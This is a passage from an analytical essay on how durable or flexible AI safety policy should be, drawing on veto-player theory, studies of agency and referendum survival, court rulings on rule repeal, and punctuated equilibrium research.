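### Deciding, and sticking to a decision

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins describe a similar trade-off for whole systems of government in *Political Structure and Economic Policy* (2000). As Haggard and McCubbins summarise the argument in *Political Institutions and the Determinants of Public Policy*, a state's *decisiveness* is its ability to make policy decisions, and its *resoluteness* is its ability to commit to past ones. More veto players make a state more resolute and less decisive, because a player who can block a policy's repeal can also block changes that would fix it. An extremely resolute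 state can't deal with urgent problems, while an extremely decisive one has unstable policies.

Conflict between veto players matters as well as their number, as in Tsebelis's theory, and Cox and McCubbins combine the two in the *effective* number of vetoes. Haggard and McCubbins class Mexico as a country that separated its powers but not its purposes, so its several institutions might have acted almost as a single veto player. Japan was the reverse, with unified powers but internally divided parties, while the United States separates both powers and purposes.

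Resoluteness can make promises believable. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* notes that even policymakers who try to maximise social welfare may break their promises, and lists many veto players among the arrangements that make policy more credible. But Cox and McCubbins argue that vetoes have another drawback, since each veto player can demand a favour in return for agreeing. An AI law that needs the consent of many veto players is therefore more likely to contain exemptions for particular companies or regions.

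Haggard and McCubbins report Shugart and Haggard's argument that a president's reactive powers, such as the veto, make policymaking more resolute, while proactive powers, such as decrees, make it more decisive. A US president has both, through the veto and executive orders.

*Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability* argues that the trade-off between commitment and flexibility is less strict, because a country with many veto players may still adjust its policies well if those players can make deals and keep them over time. For example, a party might accept a tighter AI rule that it dislikes this year because it expects the other party to accept a looser one when the evidence supports it. Such deals require politicians who work with one another for years and expect favours to be returned, conditions that the current Congress seems unlikely to meet.

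Judd and Rothenberg, in *Flexibility or Stability?*, modelled the trade-off directly. They compared a system in which the president proposes laws and a simple majority approves them with one that needs a supermajority and the president's consent. Policy moves from x₁ to x₂ over two periods, and in between a citizen invests an amount c, which pays

βc − [1 + (x₂ − x₁)²]κc²

where β is the return on each unit invested and κ sets the cost. A citizen who foresees the change does best by investing β ÷ (2κ[1 + (x₂ − x₁)²]). An expected move of 1 therefore halves investment, and a move of 2 cuts it by four fifths.

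Without private investment, the system with the stronger president is always at least as good as the supermajority system if the president wants what the public wants. With investment, the supermajority system can be better even if the president has exactly the public's policy preferences and the legislators don't. It is also better under a wider range of conditions when the ideal policy changes more often, because a president who follows the ideal policy keeps unsettling investors. But more frequent changes in presidential ideology favour the stronger presidency in this model, which is a problem for the view that turnover is the main reason to want constraints.

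For AI safety, the model is most useful where protection depends on investment, such as when auditors must hire and train staff. But in the model, returns on investment depend only on how much policy changes, regardless of which policy is in force. A company may invest confidently under a bad safety rule, but that investment would do little for the people the rule fails to protect.

### A rough comparison of the costs

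A simple calculation (the author's own, with invented numbers) compares the average yearly losses under a stable regime and a flexible one. A stable regime corrects mistakes late. It loses p × L × h, where p is the yearly chance that a policy comes to need correction, L is the delay in years and h is the harm in each year of delay. A flexible regime corrects mistakes at once but sometimes reverses a policy for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as an election. It loses q × c, where q is the yearly chance of such a reversal and c is the harm it causes.

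With L = 3, h = 1, q = 0.25 (one needless reversal per presidential term) and c = 2, the flexible regime loses 0.5 a year. The stable regime loses 0.6 a year if p = 0.2, so flexibility is better, but 0.3 if p = 0.1, which makes stability better. The two regimes lose the same amount when a policy needs correcting once every six years (p = 1/6).

Fast technical change raises p. A compute threshold that needs revision every year has p = 1, and the stable regime then loses 3 a year, or 1 if successive errors don't add up, because the rule is always out of date. Both figures are well above 0.5. Technical change can also raise h, since more capable models can do more harm under a bad rule, although h could fall if the technology moves on and leaves the rule with nothing to regulate. But a needless reversal also does more damage when models are more dangerous, and if h and c both double, the result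 of the comparison stays the same.

The formula assumes that someone notices when a policy needs correcting. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, modelled how political actors learn from rare events before they take costly steps that are hard to reverse. Learning from rare accidents can be very slow. If a rule allows a serious accident once every 20 years on average, there is about a 36% chance of none in the first 20 years. A flexible government could loosen a good rule during that time because no accident had happened. The formula also treats justified corrections as harmless, although in Judd and Rothenberg's model they discourage investment as much as needless ones.

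Its most serious omission is irreversible harm. Suppose one needless reversal in 50 allows the release of a model that causes permanent damage of 500. The flexible regime then loses another 0.25 × 0.02 × 500 = 2.5 a year, five times its original loss. A stable regime can suffer the same damage if it takes three years to tighten a rule that is too weak. The comparison would then depend mostly on which regime is more likely to have a weak rule in force when a dangerous model is ready for release, and I don't know of any good estimate of that likelihood.

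### Policies built to survive the next government

Politicians may give up flexibility to gain trust, as discussed so far, but they may also bind a policy because they expect their opponents to take it over. Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, student notes on a 1989 essay by the political scientist Terry Moe, quotes his claim that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective". *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002) describes the reasoning behind this view. Elected officials know they will lose office one day, so they limit what an agency can decide for itself. This protects the agency from sabotage but makes it less effective.

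For example, suppose an AI safety agency with wide discretion is worth 10 a year to the party that created it while that party governs, and nothing while its opponents do. An agency bound by detailed procedures is worth 6 a year whoever governs. If the party has an 80% chance of holding power, it expects 8 a year from wide discretion, which is more than 6, so it grants the discretion. If its chance is 30%, it expects only 3, so it imposes the procedures.

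In a working paper version of the model, de Figueiredo (2001) found that when election results are fairly predictable, only the group that is unlikely to win insulates its programmes. In systems with few veto points, groups are most likely to cooperate when uncertainty is greatest, plausibly because two parties with even chances each expect to need the other's restraint soon and so can agree to leave each other's agencies alone.

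A Democratic Congress that got an AI bill past President Trump would have good reason to insulate it, since his appointees would run the agency until January 2029. It could, for example, write a compute threshold into the statute. That would make the law safer from reversal, since a hostile agency head couldn't raise the threshold. It would also leave the law more exposed to drift, because even a friendly agency head couldn't lower the threshold as training became cheaper.

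Insulation is meant to stop a successor from wrecking an agency, but a successor may prefer to use the agency instead. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) examines governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. These governments add fixed criteria, records and review to make the decisions legally defensible. The same procedures can help a later government with autocratic aims, because its officials can submit an action, see whether it passes, and revise it until it does.

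In Peterson's model, an autocratic successor can succeed through open abuse, with probability F₀, or through actions that pass review. The total probability of success is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ), with μ = μ₀ + ηxs

where x is how widely the government uses the system, s is how standardised its review is, μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without any standardised system, and η is smaller when safeguards are stronger. More standardisation lowers F₀ because it exposes open abuse, but it also raises μ because officials can reuse what they learn. To take invented numbers, let μ₀ = 0, η = 1 and x = 0.5, and suppose F₀ falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and then 0.15 as s rises from 0 to 0.5 and then 1. The total risk falls from 60% to 38%, then rises again to 48%.

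That turn depends on the assumption that later rounds of standardisation expose less and less additional abuse. Peterson accepts that the danger may not appear if clearer rules shrink the legal grey areas fast enough. The paper has no data but makes testable predictions. One is that governments which expand these systems in a crisis will later undo only part of the expansion, because rebuilding procedures that many offices rely on is expensive.

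In Peterson's model, records and audits still reduce risk when they help overseers without making approval easier to game. Peterson suggests limiting how many attempts officials can make, separating those who evaluate an action from those who carry it out, and reversing abuses quickly. The paper is about AI inside government offices, but the problem could also arise in an office that approves frontier models before release. A later government might learn which technical objections hold up in court and use them against companies it dislikes, without changing the safety law.

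## How long laws, agencies and executive orders last

The comparison of stable and flexible regimes above assumed one needless reversal every four years. Researchers have measured how often real policies end, mostly in the United States and in some cases over more than a century. They found that narrow votes on state policies still matter 100 years later, yet more than half of the federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in what researchers counted and which of two statistical methods they used.

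### Survival rates and close votes

*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can also estimate a policy's *hazard rate*, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If Congress sets up 100 agencies and abolishes 4 of them in the first year, the hazard rate for that year is 4%. If it abolishes another 4 in the second year, the rate is 4 out of 96, or about 4.2%. At a steady 4% a year, about 66 of the 100 agencies would survive for ten years and 44 for twenty.

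Survival analysis can include agencies that still exist when the data end. Leaving them out would underestimate how long agencies last, and treating them as permanent would overestimate it. The method instead counts the years each agency was at risk of ending, so an agency that opened in 1990 and was still open when the data ended in 1997 adds seven years. Researchers can then check whether the hazard rate, the rate at which surviving agencies end, is higher in certain years, such as those after a new party takes the White House.

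A policy can have a low hazard rate even if the original decision to adopt it made little difference. Suppose a state banned a pesticide in 1950 and the ban is still in force. If the state would have passed the same ban in 1952 had the first attempt failed, then the 1950 vote only brought the ban forward by two years.

*Regression discontinuity* deals with this by comparing measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed. A proposal that got 50.4% of the vote was probably about as popular as one that got 49.6%, and bad weather on polling day could have changed which one passed. So if the narrow winners are in force much more often decades later, the most likely cause is that they passed. Suppose 75 of 100 narrow winners are in force after 40 years, and so are 30 of 100 narrow losers, because their supporters got them passed on a later attempt. Passing the first time then raised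 the chance of being in force by 45 percentage points, so the 75% survival rate alone would overstate the vote's effect.

### Close referendums since 1900

The economist Freitas-Groff (2023) introduced his study of how long policies last by comparing two neighbouring states. Oregon has an income tax and Washington doesn't, apparently because of choices they made almost a century ago. Oregon's voters approved their tax with 52.49% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 316-317, Progressive Income Tax Referendum (1930)*. Washington's voters also approved an income tax, in 1932, but the state's supreme court struck it down the next year. The difference between the two states may now be shrinking, since Washington's legislature has approved a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million, according to ITEP, a tax research institute.

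To find out how typical such cases are, he traced more than 800 state policies that voters had decided in close referendums since 1900. He counted a vote as close if it fell within 2.5 points of the threshold for passage, so a result like Oregon's would only just qualify. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points, according to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers.

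Most of the losers that eventually succeeded did so in the first few years or decades, after which the gap between the groups hardly changed. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) looked more closely at second attempts in local referendums on buying land for preservation. Municipalities that tried again after losing their first referendum didn't systematically revise their proposals, although voters seemed to respond well to revisions.

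These policies do not seem to persist just because many are trivial and nobody bothers to repeal them. Freitas-Groff rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and also used official forecasts of its effect on the state's budget, and neither measure predicted how persistent a policy was. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because legislatures often repeal those. The results were similar across subjects and for left-wing and right-wing policies.

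Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a short account of the dissertation, says that he also replicated the result with referendums in other countries and with legislation in Congress, though those samples are much smaller and follow policies for less time. He noticed that failed proposals in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. Losing a first vote seems to matter less when supporters can offer a milder version. In California, for example, the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI developers, a year before he signed SB 53, a less strict one.

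His explanation is that a proposal usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, after which interest returns to normal. Few people then care enough to campaign for repeal if it passed, or to try again if it failed. He found no evidence that voters change their minds after living with a policy, or that policies build their own support over time.

The last result counts against Coate and Morris's model, in which companies invest around a policy and then pay to defend it. It doesn't refute the model, because industry money may have decided the outcome for a few of the 800 policies without changing the average much. But it suggests that more policies last because nobody revisits them than because companies lobby to keep them.

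Close elections can have similarly long effects. LSE Blogs' *Elections have big consequences that last for decades* reports that when voters are almost evenly split between a Democrat and a Republican, they often keep re-electing the winner, who keeps voting the same way for an entire career. The researchers found no evidence that long-serving legislators adjust their votes to suit their districts. A narrow result may therefore affect laws for decades, even though voters could replace the legislator at every election.

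The referendum study supports the lock-in claim more directly than any of the formal models do. If a very close vote still determines the law a century later, the law can't depend much on current evidence or public opinion. The same inertia also keeps out good rules that narrowly failed, so making repeal easier would solve only part of the problem.

Measures persisted less if they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election season. These differences were modest, but they fit his explanation, since opponents have more chances to organise against a policy that stays in the news.

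Close votes can't directly show what happens to popular policies, which would probably have passed eventually anyway. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that the effect at 100 years was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support. He also had too few cases in any one field to say whether, for example, pollution rules behave differently from taxes. The study measured whether a policy was in force, not whether it worked, so a safety law would count as persistent even if nobody enforced it or drift had made it ineffective.

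### Agencies and federal programmes

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 agencies in 1923, 148 still existed 50 years later, so on average about 0.3% disappeared each year. The book became the standard evidence that agencies almost never disappear.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) argued that Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they are. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears on neither of Kaufman's lists, so he missed many of the shortest-lived agencies. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and those agencies may be less secure.

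Lewis used the government's manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory bodies, research institutions and small offices. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59%, although Lewis reports 62%. Over roughly 6,500 agency-years, the average hazard rate was just under 4% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's.

Many of these endings were reorganisations. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for instance, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. The Bureau of Mines lost most of its functions as well as its staff when Congress closed it in 1995, but Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once it has started. His 59% termination figure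 is therefore much higher than the share of policies that were reversed.

Reorganisation can still change a policy. The president's influence over an agency's work depends partly on where the agency sits in the government and how many political appointees run it. An office that tests AI models could keep all its formal duties but carry them out very differently under a new head.

The table lists the conditions that most changed an agency's risk in Lewis's main model. The figure for temporary agencies is calculated from his published coefficient.

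| Condition | Yearly risk of termination, other things equal |
|---|---|
| The president is from a different party than when the agency began | About 67% higher |
| One party controls both the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| The country is at war | About two and a half times as high |
| The agency was designed to be temporary | More than three times as high |
| A statute created the agency, rather than executive action | About half as high |

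Agencies were most at risk of being abolished when the party that created them had controlled both Congress and the presidency and the other party then took over both. Lewis puts the increase in risk at 236%. He appears to have added the separate percentages, but effects in this kind of model multiply, and his coefficients imply that the risk was almost five times as high. He estimates that such agencies were about 20% less likely to survive ten years.

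The model assumes that every surviving agency will eventually end, which may be false. Lewis tested the effect of this assumption by treating the surviving agencies as if they had lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of fixed features, such as whether a statute created the agency, became smaller but remained statistically significant.

The data mostly favour the planning claim, because party change mattered so much. If agencies ended chiefly because evidence had shown they were failing, it shouldn't make much difference who was president. But the effects of evidence and party are hard to separate. In the early 1950s, investigations found outside influence on loans from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties agreed that there was a problem, but party loyalty determined which remedy each side wanted. Democrats wanted to put the agency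 under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians end an agency only after learning how it performs, so an agency's risk of being ended doesn't simply fall with age. A new agency may be fairly safe because nobody knows yet whether it works. The model departs from an old idea in political science that agencies get safer as they age because they gain allies and habits. Daniel Carpenter's earlier estimates for agencies founded between 1865 and 1923 also showed no steady fall in risk.

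Lewis's results also weaken the case for protecting a policy by designing its agency carefully, because an agency's internal structure gives little protection if opponents can abolish it. He suggests that detailed statutes, required procedures or special budget arrangements may work better. A Congress that wanted AI testing to continue under a hostile president could therefore do more by writing the duty to test into law than by giving the testing office a carefully designed board.

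Spending programmes are also far from permanent. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that Congress commonly ends or restructures federal programmes and makes large changes to their budgets. It argues that a Congress is most likely to do this when its party make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created the programme. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that the data covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. The number of programmes that ended jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration.

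Freitas-Groff's explanation may account for much of the difference between these programmes and the state policies he studied. A state law stays in force even if no one pays attention to it. A federal programme generally needs money, so Congress has to reconsider it in each budget, which gives opponents regular chances to attack it. If that is right, an AI safety law that makes companies meet its requirements at their own expense should outlast one that depends on annual funding for inspectors.

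### Amendments, repeals and executive orders

Legislators who lack the votes to repeal a law can often amend it instead. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, 2008) followed major US laws from enactment until Congress first changed them significantly. Laws passed under divided government were more likely to be amended, plausibly because a compromise leaves both parties with something they want to fix. Any federal AI law that the incoming Democratic Congress passes under President Trump will come from a divided government, so it may avoid repeal but still change substantially.

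The longest record of outright repeals, covering 1877 to 2012, is in Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015). They found that repeal depends heavily on the majority party and is most likely when that party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. Such a party has had years to collect grievances and hasn't yet split over what to do next.

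Sharece Thrower found in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) that presidents were more likely to revoke an executive order if their ideology was far from that of the president who had issued it. Freitas-Groff notes that presidents revoke executive orders even less often than states repeal the policies in his study, although any president can revoke one alone in a day. He adds that a low revocation rate doesn't show how much an order mattered, because another president might have issued the same one.

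The low average is also a poor guide to any particular order. Suppose 95 of every 100 orders are on routine matters like federal holidays or pay scales and are never revoked. The other 5 are controversial, and the next president from the opposing party revokes them all. The overall revocation rate is then only 5%, but a controversial order lasts only until the other party wins the presidency. The 2023 order on AI safety was controversial, and it lasted less than 15 months.

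### Courts and the repeal of agency rules

A federal agency that repeals a rule may have to defend the decision in court. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to start fitting airbags or automatic seat belts in the 1982 model year. In 1981, under President Reagan, the department's highway safety agency cancelled the requirement before it took effect. The agency had learned that carmakers planned to use mostly automatic belts that drivers could detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives. The insurer State Farm and others sued.

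In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. Five justices also thought it had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly. The Court held that repealing a rule requires the same kind of justification as adopting one, so an agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence supports its decision.

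The ruling made repeal slower but didn't forbid it. The Court sent the question back to the department without ordering carmakers to install airbags. In 1984 the department issued a new rule that phased in automatic restraints unless enough states passed seat belt laws. Four justices added that it is perfectly reasonable for an agency to rethink a rule because a new president has taken office, as long as the agency stays within the law.

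In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change, and must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings or if people have come to rely on the old policy. It doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better. This gives the planning claim some legal weight, because an auditing firm that had hired staff because of a federal testing rule could argue that the agency ignored the firm's investment when it repealed the rule.

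The first Trump administration had a lot of trouble with these requirements. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked around 250 legal challenges to the administration's regulatory actions and found that the administration won only about 22% of them. Agencies usually win about 70% of such cases.

The count probably exaggerates how strongly courts protect rules. It includes guidance and other actions as well as repeals, and cases where the agency withdrew its action after being sued count as losses. Opponents also chose which actions to challenge, so the weakest decisions were the most likely to end up in court. Many of the losses were for skipping a required step, such as public comment, which an agency can fix by starting again. But starting again takes time, and if the president's four-year term ends first and the next president abandons the repeal, the rule stays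 in place.

In its second term, the Trump administration has tried to shorten the process. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal rules that they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, and to skip public comment where the law's "good cause" exception allows it. One of those decisions, *Loper Bright* (2024), ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. This makes it easier for an agency to argue that an old rule was never lawful, but judges also no longer have to accept the agency's new reading.

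*State Farm* gives little protection to the federal rules that have mattered most for AI. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on public comment and court review. The Commerce Department can therefore tighten or loosen its rules on advanced chips without justifying the change to a judge as the highway safety agency had to.

### How much of this applies to AI policy

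If AI policies ended at the average rate for Lewis's agencies, the yearly chance of reversal in the earlier comparison of regimes would be about 0.04 instead of 0.25. The flexible regime would then lose only 0.08 a year, far less than the stable one. The agency rate also includes some terminations that were not needless. But most AI safety policy lacks the features that made policies last in these studies.

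Lewis found that agencies created by executive action were about twice as likely to end as those created by statute, and much of US federal AI policy has rested on executive action. The Commerce Department, for example, set up the American AI safety institute without a law requiring it. The institute was renamed in 2025 and part of its mission changed, but Lewis's counting rule probably wouldn't treat this as a termination because the institute stayed in the same department. An office could therefore count as surviving in these statistics even after it had stopped doing what its founders wanted.

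AI policy also gets far more attention than most of the referendums did. In Freitas-Groff's account, old policies last because people lose interest in them, which hasn't happened with AI. Laws on the most capable models will probably face more repeal attempts than his averages imply, and failed proposals will probably return sooner. Less prominent provisions, such as the format of an incident report, could easily last for decades. If public interest in AI eventually fades, the rules in force then may last a long time, whether or not they are good.

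None of these studies covers a company's own policies, which have no legislature behind them. For laws, the record is still too short to estimate a useful hazard rate. Suppose ten US states pass frontier AI laws and none is repealed in the first two years. If the true hazard rate were 4% a year, the chance of no repeals in those 20 law-years would be 44%. At 8% a year, it would still be 19%, so two years without a repeal would be very little help in distinguishing the two rates. Ruling out the higher rate with the usual 95% confidence would take about 36 law-years without a repeal, or more than three and a half years for all ten states. Even that calculation assumes the laws would end independently, but a single federal preemption law could displace all ten at once.

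## Small steps and sudden jumps in policy over time

Survival statistics record whether a policy ended, so a policy that doubles or halves in size still counts as the same policy. According to *punctuated equilibrium theory*, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the early 1990s, most policies barely change for years and then, occasionally, change a lot in a short time. The name comes from biology, where it describes species evolving in bursts.

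If the theory is right, a long period with little change is weak evidence that a policy will stay as it is. The limits on change favoured in the planning claim may also lead to bigger changes when change does happen.

### From specialists to politicians and back

The theory starts from limited attention. A president or legislature can deal seriously with only a few subjects at a time, as Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Governments therefore leave most subjects to small circles of specialists, such as agency staff, committee members and the companies they deal with. Thousands of these circles work in parallel, and each makes minor adjustments to its own policies.

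In the theory, a circle dominated by a single interest is a *policy monopoly*. A monopoly needs an institution in charge of the subject and a simple, attractive public image of the policy. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) reports that Americans in 1955 believed nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter". While people believed that, outsiders had little reason to interfere.

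Policy can change suddenly when something draws outsiders in, either one big event or many small ones that add up. Americans, for example, came to see nuclear power as dangerous. Once a policy's image changes like this, politicians who used to leave the subject alone want a say in it, and most of these newcomers want change. Their involvement brings press coverage, which brings in more politicians. The newcomers write new rules and set up new agencies, which stay in place after attention moves elsewhere, and a different group of specialists takes over.

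US crime policy changed sharply in the late 1960s. Until then, the federal government had played a modest part in it. Then press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards, the three measures of attention stopped moving together, and specialists took over the subject again.

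In this theory, having many separate institutions obstructs change, as it does in veto player models, but also gives campaigners more places to try. A proposal that fails in Congress may succeed in a state, as rules for frontier developers did in California.

### Budgets and the bell curve

Researchers used budgets to test the theory on more than a few dramatic cases, because governments set budgets every year in units that are easy to compare. They calculated each budget line's percentage change from the year before and plotted how many changes there were of each size.

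If governments responded to events in proportion, these changes should roughly form a bell curve, because thousands of mostly unrelated developments affect a government each year and the sum of many independent influences tends towards that shape. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 10 percentage points. About 68 of every 100 changes would be within 10 points of the average and 95 within 20, while fewer than one in a million would be more than 50 points away.

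*Essays on Policy Dynamics* plotted inflation-adjusted changes in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, the data had far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found similar patterns in the national budgets of the United States, Canada and five European countries, as well as in US state budgets and Danish local spending. They described the pattern as a *power law*, in which each doubling in the size of a change makes it rarer by the same factor. For example, if changes above 20% are four times as common as those above 40%, then those above 40% are four times as common as those above 80%.

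*Kurtosis* measures this shape with one number. It is high when many values lie very close to the centre, many lie very far from it, and few lie in between. A single extreme value can distort the ordinary measure, so researchers often prefer *L-kurtosis*, a version less sensitive to outliers. L-kurtosis is about 0.12 for a bell curve and always below 1.

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, calculated both measures for 32 kinds of political activity in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. None of the 32 followed a bell curve. L-kurtosis was 0.48 for 62 lines of the US federal budget, 0.49 for Danish appropriations and 0.64 for Belgian budgets.

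### Whether needing more agreement makes jumps bigger

The three-country study attributes these results to *institutional friction*, the effort that rules and procedures add to every decision. It compares policy change to earthquakes, in which friction holds two plates still while pressure builds, until they slip all at once.

Suppose AI becomes more dangerous every year, and a testing rule must tighten by 1 point a year to keep up. A government that could change the rule without effort would tighten it by 1 point each year. A government that finds changes so laborious that it waits until the rule is 5 points too weak would do nothing for four years, then tighten it by 5 points in the fifth. Both governments would tighten the rule by the same total over five years. The gap builds up as it did in the veto player example, where legislators' opinions had to shift a long way before the law could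 change.

How much this matters to companies depends on whether they can predict when the jump will come. In Judd and Rothenberg's model of investment, described earlier, a steady change of 1 point a year halves what people invest. If they know only that there is a one in five chance of a 5-point jump each year, they invest about a sixth of the full amount. But if they know the date of the jump, they invest fully in the four years without one and almost nothing in the fifth, for an average of about 81% of the full amount. Friction therefore makes planning easier if jumps come on known dates, and much harder if they don't.

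If friction causes the jumps, L-kurtosis should be higher for decisions that need more agreement. Baumgartner and colleagues expected it to be lowest for the inputs to politics, such as elections and news coverage, higher for government and parliamentary activity, such as bills, hearings and laws, and highest for budgets. The table gives simple averages of their published scores, with a Danish radio news score of .025 read as a misprint for 0.25.

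| Country | Inputs | Government and parliamentary activity | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Belgium | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

Budgets clearly stand out in all three countries. The evidence for a steady rise before the budget stage is much weaker, because the American average doesn't rise between the first two columns and the Belgian figures come from only ten yearly changes.

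The friction explanation fits less well with US executive orders and statutes, which both score 0.25 even though a statute needs far more agreement. But these scores are based on how each of 19 topics' share of the total changed from year to year, not on what the orders and statutes did. If a president revoked one order on AI safety and signed another with the opposite effect, the count would show only steady interest in the topic. The scores therefore can't settle whether policies made by executive order swing more sharply than policies made by statute.

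### Objections and replies

The best evidence for the theory comes from budgets, which work differently from safety rules. A budget line is decided every year and can change by any amount, while the main requirement of a testing law usually either applies or doesn't.

Defenders can reply that the theory began with subjects such as nuclear power, and *Essays on Policy Dynamics* lists studies that found the same pattern in drug review, gun control and environmental policy. Jensen uses the theory to explain why governments sometimes make big reforms even to very entrenched welfare programmes. These studies show that rules can change in bursts, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because researchers have more reason to write about a policy that changed dramatically than about one that didn't.

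Imitation could also give budget changes this shape, without friction. Politicians take up a subject because others have, and the number involved grows explosively. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, object that earlier studies didn't separate imitation from friction. News coverage supports their point. Editors can switch subjects with almost no friction, yet stories in the *New York Times* score 0.28, higher than US statutes. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that friction can't be the whole explanation.

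A quicker procedure for amending AI rules would make sudden policy jumps smaller if friction causes them, but if imitation causes them, the quicker procedure would remove one of the few things that slow its spread.

Mixing stable and volatile budget lines can also produce the same shape. For example, the yearly changes in every line might follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 points for nine tenths of the lines and 30 points for the rest. The combined changes would have an ordinary kurtosis of about 25, compared with 3 for a single bell curve, even though no change is unusual for its own line. The actual kurtosis for the 62 US budget lines is 66.

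Policy may also jump because governments are merely responding to uneven events. Defenders reply that all the institutions in a country face the same events, so differences between them must come from the institutions. They also cite French budgets since 1820, in which the pattern is nearly as strong without the years of war and foreign occupation. These arguments deal fairly well with the objection about uneven events, but not with the one about mixing, because a budget with 62 lines may combine more dissimilar things than a list of 19 topics. Total US federal spending since 1800 is a single line and still scores 0.54, so mixing can't explain everything, although that line includes the Civil War and both world wars.

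Some criticism concerns the statistics. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn that the graphs researchers often use to identify power laws can mislead. Breunig and Jones were among those who announced the "general empirical law" in 2009. The warning is about the exact shape of the distribution, so budgets could still have unusually many huge changes without following a power law. Kaplaner and Steinebach (2022), in *Why We Should Use the GINI Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, prefer a different measure. The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, would be close to 0 if every year brought the same amount of change and close to 1 if a single year brought nearly all of it.

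The theory doesn't predict when a jump will come, which is the most important objection to it for anyone planning around a policy. Its defenders mostly accept this. They say it may be impossible to trace every cause of every budget change, so they predict how many jumps of each size there will be, much as geologists estimate how often earthquakes happen without giving dates.

Watching elections may not help much in predicting sudden jumps in policy. The three-country study mentions John and Jennings's analysis of the Queen's Speech, which sets out a British government's priorities for the coming year. Only six of the 27 largest shifts came in the first year of a new government, so a company that prepared only for elections would have missed most of them. A change of government may still raise the chance of a jump, since first years are a minority of all years.

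The theory also doesn't imply that a jump corrects a mistake. In the simple friction example, the government knows how far its rule has fallen behind and closes the gap exactly. But in the full theory, policy can jump because attention moves from one aspect of a subject to another, such as from economic growth to human rights, without new evidence about either. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* cites James True's finding that domestic politics affected US defence spending more than the collapse of the Soviet Union did.

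Corrections may also be lopsided. Baumgartner and colleagues found that budget increases were more extreme than decreases, and they suggest that governments rush into new subjects faster than they withdraw from old ones. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a budget that doubles and then returns to its old level rises by 100% but falls by only 50%. If the rest of the difference is real, a safety programme set up in a panic may outlast the danger that justified it. The lock-in claim would then hold for excessive rules as well as weak ones.

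### AI policy as a test case

No one seems to have tested the theory quantitatively on AI policy yet, and the record is probably too short to do so. Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* examines AI bills in all 50 US states from 2017 to 2025. Nine years of national totals give eight yearly changes, while the US statute series in the three-country study has 1,007. Treating each state separately would give 400, but a percentage change can't be calculated for a state that goes from no AI bills to three.

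The bell curve is also the wrong benchmark for a single policy field. Baumgartner and colleagues expect events to average out only across everything a government does, and they warn that their method may fail for a single field, such as farming in a period of extreme weather. AI may be another, because if the technology advances in jumps, rules that tracked it perfectly would also change in jumps.

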